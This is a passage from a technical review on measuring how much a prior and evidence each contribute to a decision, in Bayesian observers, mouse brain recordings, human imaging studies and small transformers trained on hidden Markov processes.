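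Even probabilities stay the same when a constant moves between the prior and the likelihood. In log-odds, the sharp picture's +0.9 could be −3.0 from the prior and +3.9 from the picture, or 0 from the prior and +0.9 from the picture, as long as every other picture's split shifts by the same constant. A true likelihood doesn't allow this shift, because the probabilities of all possible inputs must sum to one for each state, and the shift would change that sum. But a network that learned to map pictures to answers need not contain a likelihood, so it need not meet this constraint. If its output is b + f(picture), b looks like a prior, but training could have put any part of b into f.

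Moving the constant between the prior and the evidence does not change the differences between inputs. The sharp picture still favours the eagle by 2.3 more than the blurred one does. A network's outputs can therefore reveal how much stronger one piece of evidence is than another, but they do not determine where zero lies, and without a zero a single answer cannot be divided into a part from the prior and a part from the evidence.

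Acerbi and colleagues simulated two experiments to see how much these ambiguities matter. In the first, an observer reproduced time intervals drawn from a shorter or a longer range. With 500 trials in each range, the analysis recovered the prior's mean fairly well but made the prior too narrow, because it could not properly separate noise in perceiving the interval from noise in the response. Running 1,000 trials in one range helped only slightly. Measuring the response noise separately removed most of the problem. In the second experiment, where the observer judged speed at high and low contrast, the analysis recovered the prior reliably.

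More recent results are more hopeful. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, found that researchers who know the loss function can in principle recover both the prior and the way the senses encode the stimulus. When the loss function is unknown, it can be confused with the prior, but responses at several noise levels can separate the two. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* also reports that reliable recovery often takes several noise levels, and contrasts its findings with the "pessimistic picture" in earlier research. This separation must depend on some restriction on the loss function, for instance that it reflects only the size of the error, because the trade between prior and loss function that Acerbi and colleagues describe works at every noise level. These methods also assume a Bayesian observer, and can return a prior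 even when fitted to a system that is not Bayesian.

### What Wald's theorem guarantees

A theorem from statistics might seem to remove that last worry by showing that any sensible system is Bayesian. Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory, published a version in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem exactly for the finite case.

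A decision rule assigns an action, possibly a random one, to every input. Suppose the loss from each action in each state is fixed, as is the probability of each input in each state. A rule's risk in a state is its expected loss there. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. If there are finitely many states, actions and inputs, a rule is admissible if and only if it minimises the average risk under some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

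The equivalence depends on this finiteness. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, point out that even when the unknown state is a point in ordinary finite-dimensional space, an admissible rule need not be optimal under any prior unless further conditions hold.

*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that a network that minimises a cost can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some generative model and prior. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable prior exists, and *What is value*, which also relies on it, acknowledges that the pair of prior and cost is not necessarily unique. Even when the cost is fixed, more than one prior can fit the same answers. If a system only ever receives the sharp picture and the blurred one, answering "eagle" to the sharp one and "parrot" to the blurred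 one is optimal for every prior that favours the parrot by between 5 and 50 to 1. The theorem also concerns only which action follows which input, so a lookup table with the same answers satisfies it equally well without storing a prior anywhere.

### Varying the prior and the evidence separately

An experiment can learn more by changing the prior and the evidence independently. Suppose that one caption mentions a pirate and favours the parrot by 20 to 1, and another makes the two birds equally likely. An ideal system's log-odds for the eagle would be:

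| | Sharp picture | Blurred picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate caption | +0.9 | −1.4 |
| Neutral caption | +3.9 | +1.6 |

Changing the caption makes a difference of 3.0 with either picture, and changing the picture makes a difference of 2.3 with either caption. If a network's caption effect were 3.0 with the sharp picture and 1.0 with the blurred one, no single number would describe what the prior contributed. An uneven result could also come from a badly designed experiment. For example, if a caption also said that a child had drawn the picture, even an ideal system should both expect a different bird and trust the drawing less.

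In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev propose a larger design of this kind to test whether people explicitly apply Bayes' rule. People would judge the tilt of a striped patch under 64 conditions, which combine four priors, four reward schemes and four contrasts. The design needs many conditions because models with and without Bayes' rule can make similar predictions over just a few. Xue and Rahnev report that in existing tests of people's confidence in what they saw, models based on the strength of the sensory evidence have outperformed models that apply the rule, though they call these findings preliminary.

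The two coin observers respond differently to new evidence, but new evidence can't show which of the two routes a system took to log-odds of +2. With only two hypotheses, the log-odds are the entire belief, so a further observation worth +1 takes an ideal system to +3 whichever route it took. Belief weight is informative when a belief has a width as well as a centre, like a belief about a coin's probability of heads.

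### Taking the evidence away

The caption experiment measures the effect of changing the prior. Measuring the prior's whole contribution requires a baseline where that contribution is zero, such as a caption known to be neutral. An obvious alternative is to run the network without the evidence and treat its output as the prior, as Vankadaru and DuTell do when they withhold the image. Subtracting the log-odds without the image from the log-odds with it then gives the image's contribution.

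Leaving something out also changes the input, and the network may have rarely or never encountered the new input. This problem is well known in feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. These scores usually depend on a baseline that stands for missing information. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the baseline has to be a possible input, so a network cannot distinguish a placeholder from a real input with the same values. For example, a researcher may use a black image to represent a missing picture, but the network may process it as a picture of a dark room.

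Blank inputs can also distort answers in a consistent direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which a model leaned towards "healthy" after researchers blanked out parts of the input, even though the main evidence for the correct diagnosis was still visible. Someone who treated the model's output for a blank scan as its prior might conclude that the prior favours "healthy", when the blank patches themselves may have caused that output.

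No standard replacement solves this. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) found that the choice of baseline could have a "dramatic impact" on attribution quality, and that no baseline was best in all its experiments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the common all-zero baseline "often pathological", partly because scores then mix a feature's importance with its distance from zero. The problem also arises with text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and padding tokens can be just as unfamiliar to the model.

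Another option is to replace the evidence with many ordinary inputs and average the results. Bayes' rule provides a justification, because the average of the posteriors over all possible inputs, weighted by how probable the system considers each input, equals the prior:

Σ P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H)

In the pirate example, the sharp picture had a probability of 0.5 if the bird was an eagle and 0.01 if it was a parrot. The overall probability of that picture is therefore about 1 in 30, and after it appears, the system's probability for the eagle is 0.71. After all other pictures, that probability averages 0.025. Weighting the two values by how likely each case is gives an average of 0.048, or 1 in 21, which is the prior. This average equals the prior when taken over probabilities, but averaging log-odds would give a different number.

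The hard part is choosing the replacements. *Finding Structure in Language Models* distinguishes between drawing them to fit the rest of the input and drawing them independently of it. For a picture of a pirate with the bird cut out, replacements that fit would mostly be parrots, while independent ones could be anything. If the prior in question is what the system expects given the pirate, the identity requires replacements that fit. But they must also occur as often as the network itself expects, and if a researcher generates them from another model or a collection of photographs, their frequencies will reflect that source instead.

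One practical way to check an estimate of the prior is to compare the log-odds obtained with a missing image, a grey image and an average over ordinary images. If all three are similar, the estimate is more credible. If they differ widely, at least one method is measuring something other than the prior.

### Whether the parts exist inside the system

A measure computed from outputs may describe a system that never holds a prior and evidence separately. The review by Koblinger and colleagues distinguishes two ways a brain could represent uncertainty. A task-dependent system has probabilities only for whatever the current decision is about, while a fully Bayesian one has them for many features of the world at every stage of perception. If someone were looking for a bicycle at a crowded station, a task-dependent system would have probabilities only for where the bicycle is. A fully Bayesian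 system would also have them for things like the colours of half-hidden bicycles and the lighting.

Practice can teach even a system without probabilities to respond well, so Koblinger and colleagues favour tests in which people must generalise with little or no practice. In some memory experiments, for instance, people see several items and learn which one to report only after the items have disappeared. They found just two such studies that could separate the two kinds of system. In both, people appeared to hold uncertainty about several items at once, which is evidence against a purely task-dependent brain. But each trial asked about only one item, so the studies did not test whether people also represent how uncertainty about one item relates to uncertainty about another. Behaviour also cannot distinguish a fully Bayesian brain from one that tracks uncertainty about only some variables,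 because an experimenter never knows every variable in a person's internal model.

Koblinger and colleagues classify ordinary deep networks as task-dependent. Training on a standard classification objective makes the last hidden layer encode something close to the posterior for the decision, but earlier layers don't need to represent probabilities. Such a network could produce accurate probabilities without containing a separate prior that a probe could find.

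Looking inside a system requires assumptions too. *Metamers and Mixtures* (Haefner, 2025) lists two that any test of a Bayesian model on neural data needs: which variable the neurons represent, and how they represent beliefs about it. Its proposed "metamer" test avoids the second. If neurons represent a posterior, two stimuli that imply the same posterior should produce the same response, however the neurons encode it. Similarly, activations that encode only the posterior should be the same for both combinations of prior and evidence that give log-odds of +2. If the activations differ, they may contain information about the split between prior and evidence, but they may also reflect some other difference between the inputs.

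### Tests for a usable measure

Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, set out four criteria for claims that neural activity represents something. The activity should change with the quantity, do so even when related features stay fixed, ignore irrelevant changes, and affect behaviour. For example, people are less certain about the tilt of a pattern when its contrast is low, so activity that represents uncertainty should still follow it when contrast is constant. Adapting these criteria to the prior, and adding what the problems of identifiability and baselines require, gives the following tests for a measure of the prior's contribution:

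- It changes when the experimenter changes the prior and keeps the evidence fixed.
- It stays the same when only the content of the evidence changes. (A precision share should still fall when the evidence becomes more reliable.)
- It stays the same under irrelevant changes, such as a rewording of the question.
- It recovers the correct split in an artificial task where the experimenter set both the prior and the evidence.
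- It gives similar results for different reasonable ways of removing the evidence.
- It predicts answers that did not go into calculating it, such as the response to a new observation.
- If it comes from activations, changing those activations changes the answer by about the predicted amount.

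## Decoding the prior from a mouse's brain

Most of these tests need a task in which the experimenter sets the prior. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience labs, designed one for mice and recorded from 242 brain regions while 139 mice performed it. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), Findling, Hubert and colleagues searched the recordings for activity that reflects what a mouse expects before it sees anything.

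### A task with a known prior

On each trial, a striped patch called a grating appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse gets water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. For the first 90 trials, both sides are equally likely. After that, the probability of a grating on the right is either 0.2 or 0.8, and it switches between the two every 20 to 100 trials. Nothing signals a switch, so the mouse can work out which side is favoured only from recent trials.

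The experimenters control the evidence through the grating's contrast, which ranges from 100% down to zero. The companion paper *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* explains that the screen shows no grating on zero-contrast trials. The software still assigns each of these trials to a side, using the block's probabilities, and rewards the mouse for choosing that side. The log-odds then depend only on the prior. A blank image may be unfamiliar to a neural network, but these mice regularly go without evidence, because about one trial in nine has zero contrast.

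The mice chose correctly on 58.7% of zero-contrast trials, which is well above chance. Because one side is correct 80% of the time in each block, an observer that knew the block and always chose the likelier side would score 80%. One that knew the block but chose each side in proportion to its probability would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Findling and colleagues compared the mice with an observer that also chooses in proportion to its beliefs but has to infer the block from earlier gratings. That observer scores 61.1%. When they call the mice nearly optimal, they mean close to this observer's score rather than the best possible score.

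The block's effect on the mice's choices also varied with contrast, as Bayes' rule predicts. A prior of 0.8 for "right" adds 1.4 to the log-odds. With no evidence, this raises the probability of "right" from 0.5 to 0.8, but if a clear grating has already brought the probability to 0.993, the same addition raises it only to 0.998. The block shifted choices most at zero contrast and hardly at all at full contrast. A habit of turning one way would have shifted them about equally at every contrast.

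### Reading the prior before the grating appears

Findling and colleagues tried to decode the Bayes-optimal prior, which is the probability of a grating on the right given all the earlier gratings and the rules of the task. They chose this over the block itself because the mice had no way of knowing the block for certain. They calculated the prior, then fitted a linear regression to predict it from the spikes each neuron fired between 600 and 100 milliseconds before the grating appeared, just as a linear probe predicts a quantity from a neural network's activations. They scored the regression by R², the fraction of the variation in the prior that it accounts for on trials left out of the fitting.

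A high R² proves little by itself, because both the prior and the recordings change slowly. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an electrode that shifts after the first 100 trials and stops picking up a neuron. If those trials happened to be a left block, the neuron will seem to fire for "left". In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer made the same point with a satirical study in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

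Leaving trials out doesn't solve the problem, because the trials just before and after them share the same drift. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated neurons and behaviour that drifted independently of each other. An ordinary significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations, and several common remedies, including cross-validation, had false-positive rates of up to 100%.

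The remedy that Findling and colleagues took from Harris is the pseudosession, an imaginary run of the same experiment:

1. A computer generates a new sequence of blocks and gratings by the same random rules as the original.
2. The researchers calculate the optimal prior for the new sequence.
3. They refit the regression to predict this imaginary prior from the real recording.
4. They repeat this 1,000 times and compare the resulting R² values with the real one.

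The mouse never saw the imaginary gratings, so the regression can predict an imaginary prior only by coincidence, such as when a drift lines up with a block. A session counts as significant if its R² is higher than 95% of those for the imaginary priors. Subtracting the median R² for the imaginary priors gives a corrected R². In one session with 160 neurons from orbitofrontal cortex, the raw R² was 0.35 and the corrected R² was 0.28, so coincidence typically accounted for 0.07. The method works only for a variable that the experimenter randomised by known rules.

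By this test, 73 of the 242 regions (30.2%) carried information about the prior, where chance alone would produce about 12. After the researchers added a second dataset, from calcium imaging of the cortical surface, and corrected strictly for the number of tests, 58 regions (24.0%) remained. They include the primary visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, as well as motor and planning areas. The true proportion may be higher, because detecting the prior required about ten sessions per region and the median region had six.

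Early visual areas matter here because, in some theories, the brain adds the prior only when it turns a judgement into an action. Findling and colleagues argue that their result instead fits with information about the prior circulating between brain areas. They found that the prior decoded from one region often helped predict the prior decoded from another a moment later, and that these predictive links formed more loops than expected by chance. However, a third region that drives both at different delays could create the same pattern, which weakens this evidence.

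R² measures how well a linear formula can read the prior from a set of neurons, and it depends on how many neurons the electrodes reached. None of these numbers measures how much the prior contributes to the choice, because a region could hold a very clear copy of the prior that has no effect on the choice. Still, on zero-contrast trials, the mice chose "right" more often when the decoded prior favoured the right, and this relationship nearly vanished at the highest contrasts.

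### Separating the prior from the grating

The same decoding is misleading once the grating appears, because gratings on the right mostly come in blocks that favour the right. A region that responded only to the grating would therefore seem to encode the prior as well.

Findling and colleagues therefore trained a decoder to estimate the grating's contrast and side from the first 100 milliseconds of activity after it appeared. For each contrast, they counted how often the decoder's output pointed to the right, separately for trials with a high and a low prior for the right. Plotted against contrast, these proportions form two neurometric curves. (The paper's main text defines high and low as above 0.7 and below 0.3, while its methods section splits the trials at 0.5.)

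If a region carries only the stimulus, the two curves coincide, because trials with the same contrast and side show the same grating. If it also carries the prior, the high-prior curve lies above the low-prior curve. The vertical gap at zero contrast is the neurometric shift, which a grating can't have caused because none is visible on those trials. For example, if the decoder indicates right on 60% of zero-contrast trials when the prior is high and on 45% when it is low, the shift is 0.15.

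The shift was significant in 43 regions (17.8%). That is fewer than the 30.2% found before the grating, but the prior may not have faded, because the shift is a less sensitive measure. It detected the prior in only 15.7% of regions when the researchers applied it to the period before the grating. Of 40 regions that carried information about the stimulus, 25 also carried information about the prior, as expected if they combine the two. Some of the shift may come from the choice itself, since mice occasionally respond in under 100 milliseconds.

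### Posture and eye position

A mouse that expects a grating on the right may lean or look that way, so neurons that respond to posture or eye position could seem to encode the prior. This concern is realistic, because Findling and colleagues could decode the prior from wheel speed and video of the mice's paws, nose, whiskers and licking in 65 of 171 sessions.

To check, they subtracted the video-based estimate from the optimal prior and tried to decode the remainder from neurons. If the neurons reflected only posture, the decoding should have failed. Instead, recordings that predicted the full prior well also predicted the remainder well, with a correlation of 0.89. The same test with eye position, in primary visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus, gave a correlation of 0.80. So the movements tracked by the cameras cannot explain the whole signal. Untracked movements, or movements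 related nonlinearly to the prior, could still explain some of it.

### What the decoder actually found

The analysis so far treats the Bayes-optimal prior as what the mice had in their heads, but their behaviour suggests otherwise. Findling and colleagues compared several models of how a mouse might form its expectation, and the best one for most mice was a running average of the mouse's own recent choices:

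new prior = (1 − α) × old prior + α × (1 if the last choice was "right", 0 if it was "left")

The average had a median time constant of 5.45 trials, which makes α about 0.18. A single choice of "right" therefore raises the prior from 0.5 to 0.59, whether or not the choice was correct. With this shortcut, a mouse's accuracy is only 1.9% below what the optimal prior would allow.

The two strategies differ after a mistake. If a faint grating appears on the right in a right block and the mouse chooses left, an optimal observer would infer from the burst of noise that the grating was on the right, and would expect the right side more strongly. A running average of choices would instead move towards the left, making another mistake more likely. On zero-contrast trials, the mice did perform worse after an error than after a correct choice.

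The neural data showed the same pattern. The researchers had fitted the decoder to the optimal prior, which does not get worse after a mouse's errors, but the choices they simulated from the decoder's output were less accurate after errors. The decoded prior also depended on at least the last five actions. Apparently the neurons carried something close to the running average, and the decoder recovered it because the two priors usually agree.

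The regression predicted the running average better than it predicted the optimal prior, but nobody can run a proper significance test on that result. The test would need pseudosessions containing imaginary choices with the same statistics as the mouse's real ones, and generating them would take an exact model of how the mouse decides. The map therefore uses the optimal prior as its target, and the 30% figure counts regions that predict a quantity the mice probably did not compute. The figure is good evidence that activity in those regions depends on the recent history of the task, but weaker evidence about which belief the activity represents.

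Findling and colleagues argue that the signal's properties matter more than its name, even if a sceptic might call it motor preparation in motor areas and attention in visual areas. The signal predicts the mouse's choices, especially at zero contrast, and depends on the last five or six choices, not just the last one.

The reply is convincing for motor preparation, because a readiness to turn one way that builds up from experience and gives way to clear evidence functions as a prior. It is less convincing for attention, because attention changes the precision of evidence, whereas a prior shifts the answer even without evidence. The zero-contrast choices show that the mouse has a prior somewhere in its brain, but the signal in visual cortex could still be attention, directed by a prior held in another area. Switching off that signal and observing the mouse's choices would help distinguish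 these possibilities, but this study only recorded neural activity.

### Experiments that separate the two less cleanly

Brain imaging in people has instead linked prior and evidence to different regions. In *Neural mechanisms in resolving prior and likelihood uncertainty in scene recognition*, Hayashi, Katayama and colleagues (2025) scanned 30 people as they viewed six versions of a scene, from natural to unrecognisable or in the reverse order, and reported whether they could recognise each one. People recognised the intermediate versions more often if they had seen the natural one first. Activity in higher visual areas followed the certainty of the likelihood. The certainty of the prior was reflected in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that earlier studies had linked to prior knowledge.

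The study also put a number on the prior's weight. In log-odds, its model of people's answers amounts to

posterior = λ × prior + (1 − λ) × evidence

and the average λ was 0.23. The two weights must add up to 1, however, whereas under Bayes' rule each of them is 1, so the model cannot describe a person who follows the rule exactly.

A more serious weakness of the brain maps is that the prior and likelihood rose and fell together, because each trial's prior was the posterior from the trial before and the images changed in small steps. Hayashi and colleagues found that nearly every region they examined correlated with the likelihood, the prior and a third variable, surprise, and they attribute this to "high collinearity". They removed the overlap in a fixed order, so surprise kept everything it shared with the others, and the prior kept only what neither surprise nor the likelihood could explain.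 A different order might have produced a different map. They also acknowledge that likelihood and prior are hard to define for scenes in general, which makes it difficult to judge whether their model's settings are valid.

Singletary, Gottlieb and Horga (2024), in *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability*, designed their experiment to avoid the overlap. Their 23 participants estimated the probability that they were in a museum's portrait gallery rather than its landscape gallery. They read the prior as a percentage, saw one picture from the gallery, and learned how strongly one kind of picture outnumbered the other there. Across 120 trials, the correlation between prior and likelihood was only 0.085. In log-odds, participants gave the prior a weight of 0.66 and the evidence a weight of 0.50. Both weights are below the 1 that Bayes' rule requires,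 so their estimates stayed too close to 50%.

Even with this design, the prior, likelihood and posterior can't all go into one regression, because the posterior is nearly a weighted sum of the other two. Singletary and colleagues first searched the brain for activity that tracked the posterior and found a single cluster, at the left border of parietal and occipital cortex. Activity in that cluster rose with both the prior and the likelihood. An earlier study by Vilares and colleagues had found mostly separate regions for prior uncertainty and likelihood uncertainty. In that study, people learned the prior from experience and saw the evidence on a screen, which may be why the regions differed. The museum task gave both as numbers, so the shared cluster may reflect reasoning about probabilities more than perception.

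*Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024) found that signals for the prior were widespread in the brain, while those for sensory evidence were localised. Eight mice judged whether a cloud of tones was mostly high or mostly low. The researchers could decode the sound best from auditory cortex and the choice best from secondary motor cortex, but they could decode the prior about equally well from those two regions and medial prefrontal cortex.

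The two answers stayed equally likely, and the blocks changed only how much sugar water each correct answer earned, so results about this "prior" are evidence about expected reward rather than probability. Choices alone often cannot separate the two, so a brain may well treat them alike. Ishizu and colleagues also checked for movement. Running speed correlated with the prior in 55 of 95 sessions, but neurons still carried the prior in the other 40. They scored their decoders by cross-validation, which does not by itself rule out slow drift. Because blocks lasted 90 to 130 trials, drift could make a prior seem readable from every region.

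### Using the design on a network

Researchers can study a trained network in the same way, using a task with known rules and varying the prior independently of the evidence. The mouse study also suggests some precautions:

- **Test simpler priors as well as the optimal one.** A probe fitted to one prior will partly recover any other that correlates with it, such as a running average.
- **Make trials without evidence common.** The network will then treat them as ordinary inputs.
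- **Build the null from imaginary sequences.** A network with fixed weights has no drifting electrodes, but neighbouring positions in a long prompt share most of their earlier text and so are not independent samples.
- **Link the decoded prior to the answers.** It should predict them best when the evidence is weakest.

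## Small transformers trained where the exact posterior is known

Findling and colleagues knew the rules of their task, but not how the mice understood them. Researchers have more control over a small transformer because they can generate all of its training sequences from a random process they specify. The rules of that process also determine the exact posterior at each point in each sequence, which researchers can compare with the network's outputs and activations.

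These transformers are usually trained on tokens from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities. At each step it emits a token, and the probability of each token depends on the current state. The network receives only the tokens, so predicting the next one as well as possible requires estimating the probability of each hidden state from the tokens so far.

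### A two-state example by hand

Suppose a machine has two states. Before printing each letter, it switches state with probability 0.1. In state 1 it prints X with probability 0.8 and O with probability 0.2, and in state 2 the probabilities are reversed. An observer who knows these rules starts out believing the two states are equally likely, then sees X, X, O.

The first X is four times as probable in state 1, so the posterior for state 1 is 0.8. The machine may switch before the second letter, so the observer has to carry the belief forward: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This is the prior for the second letter, and Bayes' rule gives

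0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.592 / 0.644 = 0.92

The whole sequence, with log-odds in favour of state 1, looks like this:

| Letter | Prior | Prior log-odds | Evidence | Posterior log-odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | 0.80 |
| X | 0.74 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +2.4 | 0.92 |
| O | 0.84 | +1.6 | −1.4 | +0.2 | 0.56 |

Each letter shifts the log-odds by 1.4 in one direction or the other. Between letters, the possibility of a switch pulls the belief back towards 0.5, and a stronger belief loses a larger share of its log-odds. About three quarters of the log-odds remain after the first X, but only two thirds after the second. The exact calculation therefore has to go through the letters in order and can't add them up with fixed weights.

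### Reading beliefs from the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to look for these posteriors inside a transformer. Its main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 sequences can produce form a fractal inside this triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the exact posterior, and the fractal appeared when they plotted the regression's output.

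A regression with 64 input variables might produce the fractal by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. It emerged gradually over training. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

An untrained network provides a further baseline. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a transformer on sequences that were each generated by one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. An ideal observer must infer both which process is active and which state it is in. A linear map from the trained network's activations recovered the exact belief over all six states with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The 0.45 presumably arises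 because even random weights preserve much information about recent tokens. A probe with an R² of 0.45 would therefore not be evidence that a network had learned to infer anything.

Shai and colleagues also tested whether the network represents more than its next prediction. They used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. Many different beliefs about this process imply the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between beliefs in the activations matched distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that would matter only later in the sequence.

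The regression recovered this second set of beliefs only from the activations of all layers together, so probing one layer at a time would have missed them. Other researchers have built a transformer by hand that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a belief is absent. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs they found to carry out its updates.

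### How attention changes the update

The exact update processes the tokens in order, but attention reads all earlier positions at once. In a one-layer transformer, attention reads only the token embeddings at those positions. The network finishes computing the posterior for each position after the attention step, so later positions cannot use it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a network does instead. Its attention layer starts from the long-run probabilities of the states, π, and adds a separate correction for each token:

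belief = π + Σ [P(current state | that token alone) − π]

In the two-state machine, a single X raises the probability of state 1 by 0.3 at its own step. The effect then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 with each later step. After X, X, the formula gives

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.04

and after X, X, O it gives

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.63

The exact posteriors are 0.92 and 0.56. The first result isn't a possible probability, because each correction doesn't account for the evidence from the other tokens. In the trained transformers, the feed-forward network after attention transforms these sums into close approximations of the exact posterior. Piotrowski and colleagues observed the two stages as different fractals, one before the feed-forward network and one after it.

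The formula also predicted details of the weights. For Mess3, a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The measured attention weights followed this curve almost regardless of which tokens appeared. If x is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token seen one step ago counts against the state it would normally suggest. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one attention head should be unable to reproduce this effect. Transformers with one head did predict worse and represented the beliefs incompletely. Those with two heads matched the formula, because the heads had opposite effects that combined to produce the alternating signs.

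These predictions could easily have failed, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than a fractal recovered by regression. But they cover a narrow case. The formula fits best when tokens are moderately informative, and the correspondence breaks down when the first layer has many heads. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the feed-forward step only as a smooth warping, without a formula for it. In the published version, they extended the analysis to deeper transformers, where later layers refine the first layer's result.

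### Distance from the exact posterior

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) measured how far networks' outputs were from the exact answer on four tasks. Every sequence has new random rules or content, so memorising past sequences does not help.

- **Bijection.** Each of 20 inputs has its own output, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After five pairs, the other 15 outputs are equally likely for the next input.
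- **Hidden Markov tracking.** The process has five states and five symbols, and the sequence begins with a header that describes its probabilities.
- **Regression.** The network makes a prediction from six noisy examples of a linear rule with three unknown weights.
- **Associative recall.** The network sees 16 pairs of tokens and must then supply the partners of three of them.

In the second task, the header in the prompt supplies the generative model, whereas the network in Shai and colleagues' experiments had to learn its generative model during training and store it in its weights.

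Agarwal and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba, an LSTM and an MLP. Mamba and the LSTM both carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, but Mamba updates it in a way that depends more flexibly on the input. The MLP is a plain feed-forward network that receives the whole context at once. The main measure was the average difference in entropy, in bits, between the network's prediction and the exact one.

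| Network | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

On the regression task, the transformer's predictions had a divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact ones, and the MLP's had 0.22.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with three operations. Accumulation adds new evidence to a belief, like the ±1.4 for each letter in the two-state machine. Transport adjusts a belief to allow for possible changes of state, like the step from 0.80 to 0.74. Binding retrieves an earlier item by its content. On their account, the transformer performs all three, Mamba performs the first two and only approximates binding, the LSTM performs only accumulation, and the MLP performs none.

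Mamba's ranking above the transformer at transport is somewhat doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues optimised another transformer of nearly the same size (2.68 million parameters) for the hidden Markov task, and its error was 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the error in the table. Details of training can therefore matter far more than the difference between the two architectures. They describe their results as what each architecture achieved under standard training, not as its limit.

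Entropy is also an incomplete measure. A system that gives the parrot a probability of 0.8 has the same entropy as one that gives the eagle 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked the full distributions too, and found a divergence from the exact answer of about 0.0001 nats on the hidden Markov task. (They also report a total variation distance of 0.018, which is larger than Pinsker's inequality allows for so small a divergence, so at least one of these two figures is probably off.)

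Longer sequences test whether the network learned an update it can reuse. After training on 20 steps, the optimised transformer had an error of 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50, with no jump after step 20. A variant without attention in its top two layers was nearly as accurate at 20 steps, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but its error reached 1.79 bits at 50. That is a large error, since complete uncertainty about five symbols is only 2.32 bits, and it shows that the variant had not learned an update that works at any length.

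Agarwal and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian prediction minimises the standard training loss regardless of architecture, so accurate outputs alone are little evidence of how the network computes them. They also examined the transformers' internals and propose a three-stage mechanism. The first layer represents the hypotheses along nearly perpendicular directions, the middle layers narrow attention to the hypotheses still consistent with the evidence, and the late layers make the belief more precise. Attention did narrow with depth, and removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold. This shows that every layer is necessary for accurate predictions, but not that each layer performs its proposed step.

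### A belief with a sign but no amount

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, went further and changed the belief inside the network. They trained 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each on groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, has the value plus or minus. The other two, the children, each match the parent's value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the group uses. For one alphabet, no network was trained to predict the parent after seeing both children.

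If each child matches its parent with probability 0.8, one child shifts the log-odds for the parent by 1.4. Two children that agree shift them by 2.8, and two that disagree leave them at 0. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the residual stream after attention that encodes the belief about the parent, but the activation along it takes only three values (one positive, one negative and zero), so two agreeing children produce the same value as one.

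This is because attention in these networks roughly averages the tokens, and the average of two equal values is the same value. The final normalisation step restores the amount by dividing the whole vector by its size. Each token's vector also includes a component that identifies its variable, and these components partly cancel when attention averages two different tokens. The vector is therefore shorter after two children, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges the belief. In the alphabet with the missing training cases, the networks predicted the right direction but fell short of the full doubling, because the vector shrank by only 67% as much as in the other alphabets.

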